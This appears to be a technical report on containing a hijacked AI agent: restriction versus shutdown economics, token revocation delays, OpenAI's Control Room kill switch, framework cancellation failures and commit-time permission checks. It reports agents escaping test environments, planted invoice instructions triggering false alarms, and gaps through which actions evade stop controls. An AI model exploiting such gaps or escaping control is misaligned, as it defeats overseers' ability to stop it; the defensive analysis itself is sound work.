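The formula also includes the cost of the response only when the alarm is false, because it assumes that after a real theft the company would have to take the agent out of service anyway. If restricting the agent would have been enough even after a real theft, the cost of a shutdown counts whether the alarm is true or false, and the condition becomes pL > C. The threshold for restriction stays at about 1%, but a shutdown would not be justified even if theft were certain, because it would cost $50,000 to avoid a loss of $20,000.

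Wang and colleagues, by contrast, designed MI9's rules about the order of an agent's actions to miss some violations rather than halt legitimate work, because they think a mistaken halt is often the worse error. That is reasonable if the only response is a $50,000 shutdown, but when a $200 restriction is available, missing a theft costs more than restricting an agent by mistake.

### Should a person give the order?

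The main reason to automate is speed. The security company Check Point argues in ETN's Finnish article *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* that a system should stop a hijacked agent immediately and automatically, because people cannot react fast enough. OpenAI has been moving toward automatic shutdown since its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios reports that its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

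A person still has to activate Okta's kill switch. According to Okta's support page, policy violations and unusual behavior do not trigger it, and automatic triggers are planned but not available in any current release. Okta advises customers to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the manual procedure. The response therefore takes at least as long as an administrator needs to see the alert and carry out the steps.

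The most common objection is that restrictions disrupt work. The same ETN article reports Check Point's warning that users will look for ways around security controls that interrupt work too readily. Check Point prefers to block the dangerous action and offer the agent a safe alternative. In its own experiments, this prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no security controls. However, Check Point sells security products and ran the experiments in a research setting. The method also can't restrain a thief, who has no reason to accept the safe alternative.

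Most warnings about disruption concern very broad shutdowns. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* (2026), an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that shutting down all of a company's AI to stop one agent would do more damage than the incident. It says companies should instead be able to revoke one agent's access to one system while everything else keeps running.

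In *AI Kill Switches*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on November 12, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) similarly warn policymakers that the broader a kill switch's effect, the more collateral damage it may cause. They recommend looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, though they say a serious enough incident may justify a broad shutdown. Their argument supports automatically restricting one agent far better than automatically shutting down a whole system.

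An attacker can also trigger stops on purpose, which is a harder problem. To disrupt the invented company's payments, an attacker could send an invoice with planted instructions telling the agent to use a canary credential. The resulting alarm would look like a theft. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9's own controls are a potential target and that nobody has yet tested them against deliberate attacks.

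Ten false alarms would cost the company $2,000 if each led to a restriction and $500,000 if each led to a shutdown. An attacker could also use false alarms to make real ones less credible. If they added 1,000 false alarms to the roughly 109 alarms in the earlier example, only 9 in 1,109, or about 0.8%, would be correct, which is below the 1% threshold for restriction. Staff might then switch off the automatic response, giving a real thief more time.

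To make false alarms harder to trigger, the company could require evidence that is difficult to fake before it restricts an agent, such as a request signed with a valid credential from an unfamiliar machine. A malformed request that merely names the agent should not be enough, because anyone who knows the name could send one. The company could also have a person investigate after, say, the third automatic restriction in a day. The agent should stay restricted during that investigation, because otherwise an attacker could set off three alarms to get the restriction lifted and then begin the theft.

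People may also disagree about who has the authority to stop an agent. IT Brew asks whether, when AI is part of a business product, the decision belongs to the vendor or the customer's chief information officer. At the invented company, the finance department depends on the agent, the engineers run it, and an outside firm may operate the payment service. Feldgoise and colleagues advise identifying who controls each possible measure and how to reach them. Before an incident, the company needs to do this and write down the automatic rule, who approved it, which permissions the program may remove, and who can overrule it.

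Restricting an agent requires someone who can carry out the order as well as someone with the authority to give it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut power to an AI system that had escaped control. They criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. A company has the same problem if its engineers have permission to restrict the agent but no access to the payment service's settings.

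### Legal duties to be able to stop a system

The law places few such duties on an ordinary business with an invoice agent. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system and bring it to a "safe state", according to RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch* (2026). An invoice agent would not normally count as high-risk, and The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI providers to be able to suspend individual accounts or shut down a whole system. It covers a system only if it took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and the provider offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries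 an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee on November 26. In the United Kingdom, Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would have created emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centers, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. TechRadar says the government rejected it because Britain cannot simply turn AI off and blocking models at home would not prevent their misuse elsewhere. An earlier version in the House of Commons would have required data center operators to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Miller's opinion article *Cyber security* says the bill does contain a narrower clause that lets the government gather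 information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Members of Parliament were still voting on changes to the bill on November 24, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026).

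## How quickly can stolen access be cut off?

After a stop order, the time to containment depends mostly on how each service checks tokens. At the invented company, enforcement took 38 minutes because the payment service did not act on revocation.

### Why a revoked token keeps working

Many services check an access token without contacting the authorization server. They verify the signature with a public key they downloaded earlier and compare the expiry time with their own clock, so they continue to accept a revoked token until it expires.

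Galluzzo and Regenscheid call this arrangement stateless. In a stateful system, a central server keeps the current status of every session, and applications query it. They write that stateful systems are usually considered more secure because an administrator can revoke a session centrally. However, a central server can be too slow for a large decentralized system, and stateful systems rarely work between organizations. If an outside firm runs the invented company's payment service, the service where a thief can do the most harm is also the hardest to connect to the company's own records.

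Even a service that queries a central authorization server may accept a revoked token for a while, because it may cache (store and reuse) the server's answers to reduce traffic. If it caches answers for 30 seconds and received "valid" one second before the revocation, it will accept the token for another 29 seconds. The authorization server may also run as several copies in different places, and each copy will keep answering "valid" until the revocation reaches it.

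Stolen access is also harder to cut off when one login produces many access tokens for different services. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that cutting off all of them can be "extremely complicated if not technically impossible" in a stateless system. An agent with 20 tools may hold 20 tokens, and each service may check tokens differently.

### Calculating enforcement time

Three quantities determine when a service stops accepting a stolen token. For service i, let

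- p be the delivery delay, the time from the stop order until the revocation reaches the service or the server it queries
- c be the cache time, the longest the service may go on using an old answer
- r be the time left before the stolen token expires

In the worst case, the service stored a "valid" answer just before the revocation arrived, so it rejects the token after p + c. If the token expires before that, it stops working after r instead. The service is therefore closed to the thief after

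min(pᵢ + cᵢ, rᵢ)

If the service never learns of revocations, p is infinite and the token works until it expires. The thief keeps some access until the last service closes, so the enforcement time E for the whole incident is the largest of these values:

E = maxᵢ min(pᵢ + cᵢ, rᵢ)

Suppose monitoring had detected the thief sooner and the stop order had come at 10:10, when all three access tokens had 50 minutes left.

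| Service | Delivery delay | Cache time | Token life left | Closed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | 1 second | 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Supplier register | 5 seconds | None | 50 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Payment service | Never learns | Not applicable | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |

The enforcement time is 50 minutes. Removing the document store's cache would cut off access to that service 30 seconds sooner but leave the enforcement time unchanged. If the company connected the payment service to its revocation records and that service cut off access within 20 seconds, the enforcement time would fall to 31 seconds.

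The order in this example comes 12 minutes earlier than in the original story, but containment still comes at 11:00. Enforcement time therefore rises from 38 minutes to 50, even though the company has the same controls and caught the thief faster. This happens whenever token expiry determines the time of containment, so enforcement time should be judged alongside that clock time.

The formula holds only if the authorization server already refuses the refresh token. If access tokens last 60 minutes and blocking renewal takes 10 seconds, a thief with the refresh token could obtain a new access token in the ninth second and keep using the payment service for about an hour after the order to cut off access. Blocking renewal should therefore come first.

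The delivery delay also includes any time a person needs to act. If an engineer has to sign in to three administration pages and spends three minutes on each, the delivery delay for the last service is nine minutes. A program that sends all three revocations at once avoids the wait.

The formula gives a maximum, and most stops will be faster. If the stop order arrives at a random point in the document store's 30-second cache period, the wait averages 15 seconds and the closing time averages about 16 seconds. A few quick test results therefore don't show how long the slowest stop could take.

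### Shorter token lifetimes

Shorter-lived access tokens reduce r at every service. If the invented company uses five-minute tokens and blocks renewal, its enforcement time is at most five minutes, even though the payment service still doesn't check for revocation. If the company runs the authorization server that issues the tokens, it can make this change without the payment firm's help, because the payment service already checks expiry times.

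Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that riskier resources need shorter token lifetimes than their general one-hour limit, and they want cloud providers to let customers choose them. Short lifetimes are less disruptive for an agent than for an employee, because software can renew a token without anyone logging in again.

The first drawback of short-lived tokens is more traffic to the authorization server. A token that lasts 60 minutes needs 24 renewals a day, and one that lasts five minutes needs 288. For a company with 1,000 agents that hold three tokens each, switching from 60-minute to five-minute tokens raises the load from 72,000 renewals a day to 864,000, or from about one a second to 10. Most servers can handle that. One-minute tokens would raise it to 50 a second.

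The larger drawback of short-lived tokens is that more agents lose access when the authorization server goes down. Suppose that agents renew their tokens only at expiry, that expiry times are spread evenly, and that the server is down for 10 minutes. With 60-minute tokens, about 10 in every 60 agents, or 17%, lose access before the server comes back, compared with all of them with five-minute tokens. Renewing early helps, but an agent that renews a five-minute token at the halfway point is only sure of keeping access through an outage of up to two and a half minutes.

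A token can also work for a short while after it expires, because services often allow for small differences between machines' clocks. If the payment service allows five minutes, a five-minute token can work for ten.

### Checking with the authorization server

With an online check, the time needed to cut off access no longer depends on the token's lifetime. The service sends each token it receives to the authorization server, which confirms whether the token is still valid. If the service doesn't cache these responses, a revoked token stops working as soon as the revocation reaches the server handling the check.

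Checking every request adds an exchange that the request must wait for. An agent that makes 20 requests a second to one service creates 20 checks a second. Caching the result for 30 seconds cuts this to one check every 30 seconds, a 600-fold reduction, but a thief could keep access for up to 30 seconds after it is revoked.

A company can avoid much of this trade-off by checking some actions online every time and using cached answers for others. The accounts-payable agent may read thousands of invoices a day but send only 200 payments. Checking each payment online adds little load, and the document store can keep using a cache. This shortens the delay in blocking payments, though a thief could still read documents until the cached answer expires.

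A gateway can make the check on behalf of several services. In Ghifiardi's laboratory test of this approach, the first refusal came within 303 milliseconds. The approach works only if the services reject any request that bypasses the gateway.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest that token issuers consider two further specifications, both still drafts when they wrote. With the Token Status List, the issuer publishes a compact list of token statuses, so a service can check many tokens with one download instead of a separate query for each. How quickly a service detects a revocation then depends on how often it fetches a new list. The Global Revocation specification lets another system request that an authorization server revoke all of a user's tokens at once. That helps when a company knows whose access to stop but not which tokens the thief has, although services that check tokens only locally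 still won't detect the revocation.

### Sending revocations to the services

The authorization server can also notify services when something changes. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, publishes two specifications for this. Its Shared Signals Framework defines how one system sends signed security messages to another, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the messages for events such as a session ending or a credential changing.

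In Darimont's talk *Your JWT Is Valid. Should Your API Still Trust It?*, listed for an October 2026 conference, the senders and receivers include identity systems, gateways and the services themselves. (A JWT is a common format for signed tokens.) After the stop order, the invented company's authorization server would send one message to each of the three services, and each service would add the agent's session to its local list of sessions to refuse. Routine requests would create no extra traffic, because messages go out only in response to events such as a stop order.

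Galluzzo and Regenscheid cite US government guidance, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), which recommends that organizations consider sharing signals in this way. They add that the benefit depends on which signals a partner sends and on how prompt and accurate those signals are. Neither OpenID specification guarantees a delivery time, so a company that relies on them has to measure the delay itself.

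The main danger is that a revocation message gets lost. If the payment service is restarting when the message arrives and the sender doesn't try again, the stolen token works until it expires, and nobody may notice. The receiving service should confirm each message, and the sender should repeat any unconfirmed message and alert the responders if it keeps failing. If the message still doesn't get through, the responders have to wait for the token to expire unless they have another way to close the service.

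Microsoft uses the same approach in its cloud under the name continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account, for example, Microsoft's identity system notifies participating services. Each service then refuses the account's existing token and directs the program that sent it to get a new one, which the identity system won't issue. Ignoring that direction doesn't help a thief, because the service has already refused the request.

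Microsoft gives longer-lived tokens to programs that support the scheme, since it no longer relies on expiry to end access. This reduces renewal traffic but makes r larger in the formula, so if a notice fails to arrive, the thief has more time than an ordinary token would allow. The scheme also covers only the services and programs that support it. A company whose agent uses Microsoft for email and another firm for payments would still need a separate way to cut off access to the payment service.

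### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

When revocation relies on a pushed message, the agent keeps its access if the message doesn't arrive. With a lease, the service or gateway instead holds a permission for the agent that expires after, say, 30 seconds unless the authorization server keeps renewing it.

Unlike a short-lived token, a lease keeps the permission at the service, where it governs every copy of the token. If only the authorization server can renew the lease, a thief can't extend it with a stolen refresh token. If ℓ is the time left on the lease, the service closes after min(p + c, r, ℓ), so a 30-second lease closes it within 30 seconds even if the stop message never arrives.

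Each lease needs at least two renewals a minute. For the 1,000 agents with three services each, that is 100 renewals a second, although the server can combine many agents' leases in one message. The payment firm would have to build support for leases, which it may not do for one customer. Any break in the connection longer than 30 seconds stops the agent's work, even if there has been no theft.

The table compares the methods for one service, using the example lifetimes and assuming renewal is already blocked. Any delivery delay mentioned in the table adds to the time listed.

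| Method | Longest delay after the stop order | Regular traffic | Effect if the authorization server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local check, 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 1 renewal an hour | Agent works until its token expires |
| Local check, 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 12 renewals an hour | Agent stops within 5 minutes |
| Online check, no cache | Delivery delay | 1 check per request | Agent stops at once if the service refuses unchecked requests |
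| Online check, 30-second cache | Delivery delay plus 30 seconds | Up to 2 checks a minute | Agent stops within 30 seconds on the same condition |
| Pushed message | Delivery delay, or the token's remaining life if the message is lost | None for routine requests | Agent works until its token expires, but no revocations arrive |
| 30-second lease | 30 seconds | 2 renewals a minute | Agent stops within 30 seconds |

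Five-minute tokens are the sensible first step for the accounts-payable agent because they work at all three services without changing how those services check tokens. The company can then add an online check or pushed messages at the payment service to cut the delay to seconds. If the faster method fails, the tokens' short lifetime still limits the damage.

If the payment service can only check tokens locally and the tokens already issued are long-lived, the company has two emergency options. It can have the payment firm disable the agent's account, which depends on how fast that firm responds. Or, if the company controls the authorization server, it can withdraw the signing key. Galluzzo and Regenscheid explain that an issuer usually does this by removing the key from its published list of public keys, so that services stop accepting signatures made with it. But this invalidates every token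 the key signed, including those of agents unconnected to the theft. Services that have cached the old key list may also keep accepting the stolen token for some time.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires cloud providers to tell their government customers how revocation works and how far it reaches. A private company can ask for the same information before it gives an agent access to a service. The company needs to know whether revocations reach the service at all, how long the service caches revocation status, and how large a difference between clocks it tolerates.

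### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI's announcement *Control Room* (November 9, 2026) gives the most detailed published example of an online check for AI agents. It describes a central system that tracks jobs using models across the company's research infrastructure, including training runs, evaluations and data processing, and can stop them. OpenAI built the system after several incidents in which its agents got out of their test environments, and after a September training run that should have stopped automatically. NDTV reports that the run continued until someone shut it down by hand about 2.5 hours later.

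Control Room connects three things. The workload is the code of the research job, the inference engine runs the model and produces its output, and the Control Room service decides which jobs may have output. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. A researcher starts a job, and its code registers with Control Room, which returns a job identifier. The registration links the job to an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe to carry out.
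2. The code attaches the identifier to each request it sends to an inference engine.
3. Before it fulfills a request, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to run.
4. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. When the engine next checks that identifier, Control Room denies permission, and the engine refuses the request.

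A job can use several models at once. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that they all work under the same identifier, so one order stops output from every engine serving the job.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engines because researchers write the job code, which varies from team to team and changes often. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the company considers such code unsuitable for critical safety protections. The engines have fewer and more uniform routes for requests, so the company can apply one check to all of them. The check can stop a faulty or compromised job without relying on that job's code.

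OpenAI says it can stop a job within 35 seconds. Its announcement measures this from a "decision to intervene". A more exact statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, measures it from when Control Room receives the instruction until "further progress is no longer possible". OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache of permissions, which it needs because of the volume of requests. An engine can briefly keep serving a stopped job because an earlier approval is still cached. In the formula, 35 seconds is the upper limit of p + c.

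The company says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. To get close, it would have to either check every request afresh, creating the traffic the cache is meant to avoid, or send each stop order to the caches so that they discard the old approval immediately.

Control Room's 35 seconds don't include the time needed to decide to stop a model. An AI model monitors the training of OpenAI's most advanced models and can order a stop itself, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. When people review an alert, the decision can take much longer. In an account of the safeguards for its Astra model, OpenAI says that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they use the full 30 minutes, the 35 seconds are about 2% of the time from alert to stop. The monitoring also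 uses roughly 20% as much computing power as producing the model output it watches.

Like the model block in MuleSoft's product, Control Room cuts off only model output, so it would not stop a thief who has copied a token. ETV Bharat points out that the job's own code also keeps running after a stop. That code can still use any valid credential it holds for work that doesn't require the model. Actions that began before the stop are another problem. Control Room also doesn't cover the models OpenAI serves to customers, which Raj reports run on more centralized infrastructure with separate controls. The check would also miss any model running outside the system, so OpenAI continuously looks for such models, according to The Insider.

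The figure also comes from the company itself. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published independent measurements of Control Room under different operating conditions, or how often Control Room has stopped jobs and how many stops followed false alarms. The explanation for the delay is plausible, since a cache with a fixed time limit produces this kind of maximum delay. But a maximum derived from the design can be wrong if, for example, one group of engines has an older setting.

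The design is still a useful model for stolen credentials. If the payment service checked each token with a central server and cached the answer for no more than 35 seconds, a copied token would stop working about as fast as an OpenAI job does. OpenAI owned both sides of the check, while the invented company owns only the authorization server and has to persuade the payment firm to query it.

### The price of failing closed

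When a central check is unavailable, a system that depends on it can fail closed, which means refusing requests until the check works again, or fail open, which means letting them through. Control Room fails closed, so if a fault or an attacker disables it, the engines deny all requests for model output until it recovers. The Insider reports that in early November this rule already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models and was to cover the rest within days.

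The case for failing closed is strongest when an attacker might cause the outage. If the payment service failed open, a thief who feared revocation could flood the authorization server with traffic and keep using the stolen token until the flood ended. Failing closed would block the thief during the flood, along with everyone else.

An outage of the authorization server also stops legitimate agents. Suppose the payment service and the authorization server each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. A payment that needs both succeeds about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999), so the agent's expected downtime for payments rises from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5. The total disruption is greater, because a failure of the authorization server stops every agent at every service that relies on it, not only payments.

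A backup authorization server helps if it and the main server fail for different reasons. Two independent servers that are each available 99.9% of the time would both be down for only about 30 seconds a year. In practice, one mistake can disable both. On December 11, 2024, all of OpenAI's services became badly degraded or unavailable, and the last took more than four hours to recover fully. OpenAI reports that the cause was a change to its monitoring software, rolled out across all its computer clusters. The same kind of change could take down an authorization server together with its backups, although no permission check failed that day. Updating one server at a time, and checking that it still works before updating the next, makes a shared failure less likely.

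As a compromise, some companies will want a service to keep using its last stored answer for a limited grace period during an outage. This keeps agents working through short faults, but it also gives an attacker a reason to cause an outage. If the document store normally caches answers for 30 seconds and allows 10 more minutes when the authorization server is unreachable, an attacker who can cause an outage can extend the cache time to 10.5 minutes. The enforcement-time calculation should therefore include the grace period.

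The better compromise is to set a separate rule for each action. The payment service can refuse the agent's payments as soon as the check fails, while the document store allows reading for a few more minutes. In effect, every agent enters restricted mode during the outage, and the finance staff send payments by hand. The payment service must store this rule locally, since it can't receive instructions from an authorization server that is down. Staff also need a way to log in that doesn't depend on the same server, or the outage will lock them out too.

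Recovery needs planning too. In a separate incident at OpenAI, an automatic safeguard paused some changes to how the company allocated computers to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the queued changes ran at once and took several inference engines out of service, causing about 30 minutes of disruption, according to OpenAI. An authorization server that has just come back could face a similar rush if 1,000 agents try to renew their tokens in the same second. Having each agent wait a random time before retrying spreads out the load. The server should also process any waiting revocations before it issues new tokens, because a thief's renewal request may be in the same queue.

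## What happens to work already under way when the stop order arrives?

Revoking a token makes a service refuse new requests that carry it, but has no effect on a request the service accepted a minute earlier, because the service checked the token on arrival and may not check it again. At the invented company, a fraudulent payment could therefore go out after every stolen credential had stopped working.

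### One payment from request to bank

Suppose the payment service now receives revocations and refuses a revoked token within 20 seconds of the stop order. It queues payments and sends them to the bank in a batch every five minutes. The thief submits a payment at 10:21:30, the engineer gives the stop order at 10:22:00, and the next batch leaves at 10:25:00.

| Period | Where the payment is | What can still stop it |
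|---|---|---|
| Before 10:21:30 | Not yet submitted | Revoking the token |
| 10:21:30 to 10:25:00 | In the payment service's queue | Canceling the payment, pausing the queue, or a new permission check before the batch leaves |
| After 10:25:00 | At the bank | Only the bank, if it can return the money |

When the engineer gives the stop order, this payment is already in the queue, so revoking the token won't stop it. The company still has three minutes to cancel it, but only if somebody checks the queue.

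*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, defines the commit point as the moment after which a tool can no longer undo its action by itself. For this payment, that is 10:25:00. Some payments have more than one commit point. A card payment often begins with an authorization, which reserves the money, and ends with a capture, which takes it. Khan notes that refusing the capture doesn't cancel the authorization, so someone has to do that separately.

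The queue also lengthens the enforcement time, because a request that a service accepted just before it began refusing the token may still be waiting. If qᵢ is the longest possible wait at service i, the earlier formula becomes

E = maxᵢ [min(pᵢ + cᵢ, rᵢ) + qᵢ]

For the payment service, that is 20 seconds plus five minutes in the queue. If the service checked for revocation again just before sending each batch, the total would fall to 20 seconds.

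### Jobs that outlast the token

Scheduled work can run much later than five minutes after the stop order. If the agent or the thief has scheduled a payment for Friday, it may still go out then, days after the company has closed the incident.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists other ways for authority to outlast the program that first held it, including queued messages, timers, reservations and tokens passed to other programs. In the paper's example, an operator receives confirmation that a task is canceled, revokes its token and sees its process exit. All three signals are accurate, but a remote program still acts on a message from the task that was already in a queue elsewhere.

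Work may continue even after the stop is confirmed. Two common protocols, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting agents to each other, treat cancellation as a request. According to Zhu and Wang, neither guarantees that the underlying work has stopped.

Their remedy has three parts. The company retires the old authority so that no new work can start under it. Every service that can still carry out an action then installs a block, called a fence, against work that depends on that authority. Finally, the company accounts for each outstanding item. They tried this in 17 small cases on one computer. Canceling the task alone let a late action through in both cases that tested it, and so did retiring the authority without a fence in the one case that tested that. When the authority was retired and the fence was installed, the fence refused the late action every time, including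 after a restart. The tests involved no outside services, so they support the logic of the method but don't show that a payment firm could carry it out.

Zhu and Wang also allow a third result besides "stopped" and "not stopped". If a service can't report what remains in its queue, the result is indeterminate, however long the company waits. A company that records containment times would benefit from using the same rule.

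### Stop controls in six agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a software library that runs the model, calls the tools and provides ways to pause or cancel a run. Khan set out four requirements for these controls:

1. While a run is waiting for a person's approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
2. An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
3. When a paused run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
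4. Once the caller sees that a run has been canceled or has timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

The frameworks' makers don't formally promise any of this. Khan argues that the documentation and the names of the controls lead operators to expect it, and that the gap is dangerous whether it comes from a bug or a design choice.

He tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that recorded exactly when an action took effect. The programs used no AI model, so a model's unpredictability could not affect the results.

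| Framework | Action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats on resumption | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, for some tools | No |
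| CrewAI | No approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | Yes, but the caller hears of the timeout only afterward |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approval failure occurs when a framework runs two branches of a task at once. If the accounts-payable agent requests approval on one branch and sends a payment on the other, the framework pauses only the first branch. The payment goes out while the finance manager is still reading the request, so a rejection comes too late to stop it.

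The resumption failure happens when a framework restarts a step from the beginning. Both versions of LangGraph do this, so an agent that pays a supplier and then pauses for approval can pay the same supplier again when it resumes. The three frameworks that passed this test save completed work and don't repeat it.

Cancellation fails most often when a tool runs on its own thread, a separate line of execution inside the program. The framework reports that the run has stopped, but the thread finishes its work anyway. Some timeouts fail in the same way. OpenAI's framework avoids one version of the problem because it doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt.

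It is less certain how often the approval failure would occur in practice. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions in the same step as an approval request took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 later actions did. The failure is therefore close to certain once a model puts an action in the same step as an approval request. Khan then ran four models on three tasks that tended to produce this combination. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from none of 300 for a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 for GPT-4o. On a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, the models produced 71 batches of tool calls that included an action needing approval, none of which also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did combine two or more consequential actions in 9 of its 52 batches. Khan concludes that the failure is severe but probably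 uncommon in ordinary work.

### A gate that must admit every action

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a separate program that each tool must check before acting. The tool submits the identity of the run and a fixed label for the action, such as "pay invoice 4417". SoundGate blocks the action if an operator has canceled the run, if the same action has already gone ahead, or if a person has rejected it. If the action needs approval, SoundGate holds it until someone decides. Otherwise it lets the action proceed. A leftover thread can keep computing after a cancellation, but it can't complete its payment.

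In another 1,200 runs with the same models and tasks, no action went through despite the pause. In 20 customer-service episodes, which typically took more than 37 seconds each, SoundGate approved all 20 legitimate writes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds per write. A version that saves each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash can't erase a cancellation, took about 7 to 11 milliseconds.

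The guarantee depends on every action passing through the gate. A developer adds about 20 lines of code to route tools through it, but a tool the developer forgets to route can still act without being checked. Khan therefore also tested operating-system rules that let the agent's tools connect only to SoundGate. With these rules, a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of sending a payment that bypasses the gate. These network rules don't cover actions through shared files or memory, which need further restrictions.

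The condition is harder to meet after credential theft, because a thief with a copied token can bypass SoundGate. The company would have to make the payment service refuse requests that don't come through SoundGate, or else never give the agent the token. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes designs that take the second approach, in which an intermediary holds the service credentials, checks what the agent may do and carries out the operation itself. The agent's log file would then contain no reusable payment token.

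SoundGate also can't recall an action it has approved. If the stop order arrives after approval but before the bank receives the payment, the payment still goes ahead.

### Checking permission at the moment of commitment

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes closing that gap by having the service that performs an action check current permission in the same indivisible operation that makes the action permanent. The service then never relies on an outdated permission check. If permission is revoked before the operation, the operation fails, and if it is revoked later, the action is already complete.

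The check must look for a live approval of the exact action. Suppose a manager approves a payment while the supplier's record is at version 7. Someone then changes the bank details, creating version 8, and a second manager approves payment to the new account but later withdraws that approval. A poorly designed check might accept the first approval as live and the second as matching the current record, and let the payment through, although nobody currently approves paying the new account. Santos-Grueiro's rule requires a single approval that is both live and given for the current version.

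He found the underlying problem in 17 security notices describing flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it, such as someone rewriting a script after a person had approved running it.

Santos-Grueiro tested the proposal on two existing systems. One was LangChain, a framework related to LangGraph. He had five models request changes to support tickets, then altered the facts behind the approvals before the changes took effect. LangChain applied all 28 writes whose approval was no longer valid. In matching runs with the added check, it refused all 28. The models could not notice the problem because they took no turn between the change in facts and the write.

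The other test used OpenHands, a coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the fixes after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. A system that checked only whether the code was up to date published all 12 fixes. A system that also checked permission published none of them, but published all 12 in runs where permission remained. These results follow largely from the design, since a system that never checks permission can't detect its loss. They show that the check works with real agent software, but they don't measure how often agents act on withdrawn approvals.

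An ordinary check immediately before the request did not prevent the write in any of the 15 runs in which the approval disappeared between the check and the write.

The method is simplest when one organization controls both the approval and the action. If an outside firm runs the invented company's payment service, the firm's database can't lock the company's approval records while the service sends a payment. The approval system instead issues a reservation, which permits one exact action, works once and expires quickly. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same operation as the payment.

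A payment can still go through after the company revokes its approval if the service already holds a reservation. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each system's clock is off by at most ε, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε after the reservation is issued. A one-second reservation limits the delay to about a second. Very short reservations may expire before the service can use them. With 16 programs working at once on separate records on one cloud machine, about 95% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond limit and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. Since the invented payment service sends batches every five minutes, it should request each reservation just before sending the batch. A reservation issued when the payment entered the queue would have to last five minutes, which would bring back the original delay.

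The initial check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer with Santos-Grueiro's software than with a simpler program enforcing the same policy. The larger burden is on the firm performing the action, which has to build the final check into its own system.

### A second agent with its own token

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has started a second agent to check suppliers' tax numbers and has obtained a separate token for it. Revoking the first agent's token doesn't revoke the second agent's. The company could have its authorization server record which tokens came from which, and then revoke the original and every token derived from it.

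This goes too far if the purchasing department also uses the checking agent, because purchasing would lose a working agent over a theft in accounts payable. *VERA* (2026) addresses this by revoking the link between two agents instead of the agent's credential. The checking agent loses the authority it received from accounts payable and keeps what it received from purchasing. According to the paper, the standard methods of revoking digital certificates can't do this, because they cancel a credential and not a single relationship.

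Another risk of keeping the agent running is that a job that accounts payable started could continue under the checking agent's remaining permission, although purchasing never authorized it. Zhu and Wang would allow such a job to continue only if the system explicitly moves it to purchasing's authority and that authority alone is sufficient.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, a design that applies the idea of a lease to a chain of agents. Each delegated credential depends on regular proof that the agent above it is still active. When the proofs stop, the credentials below stop working within a time limit that depends on assumptions about timing and keys. A thief who had copied the key used to make the proofs could presumably keep supplying them.

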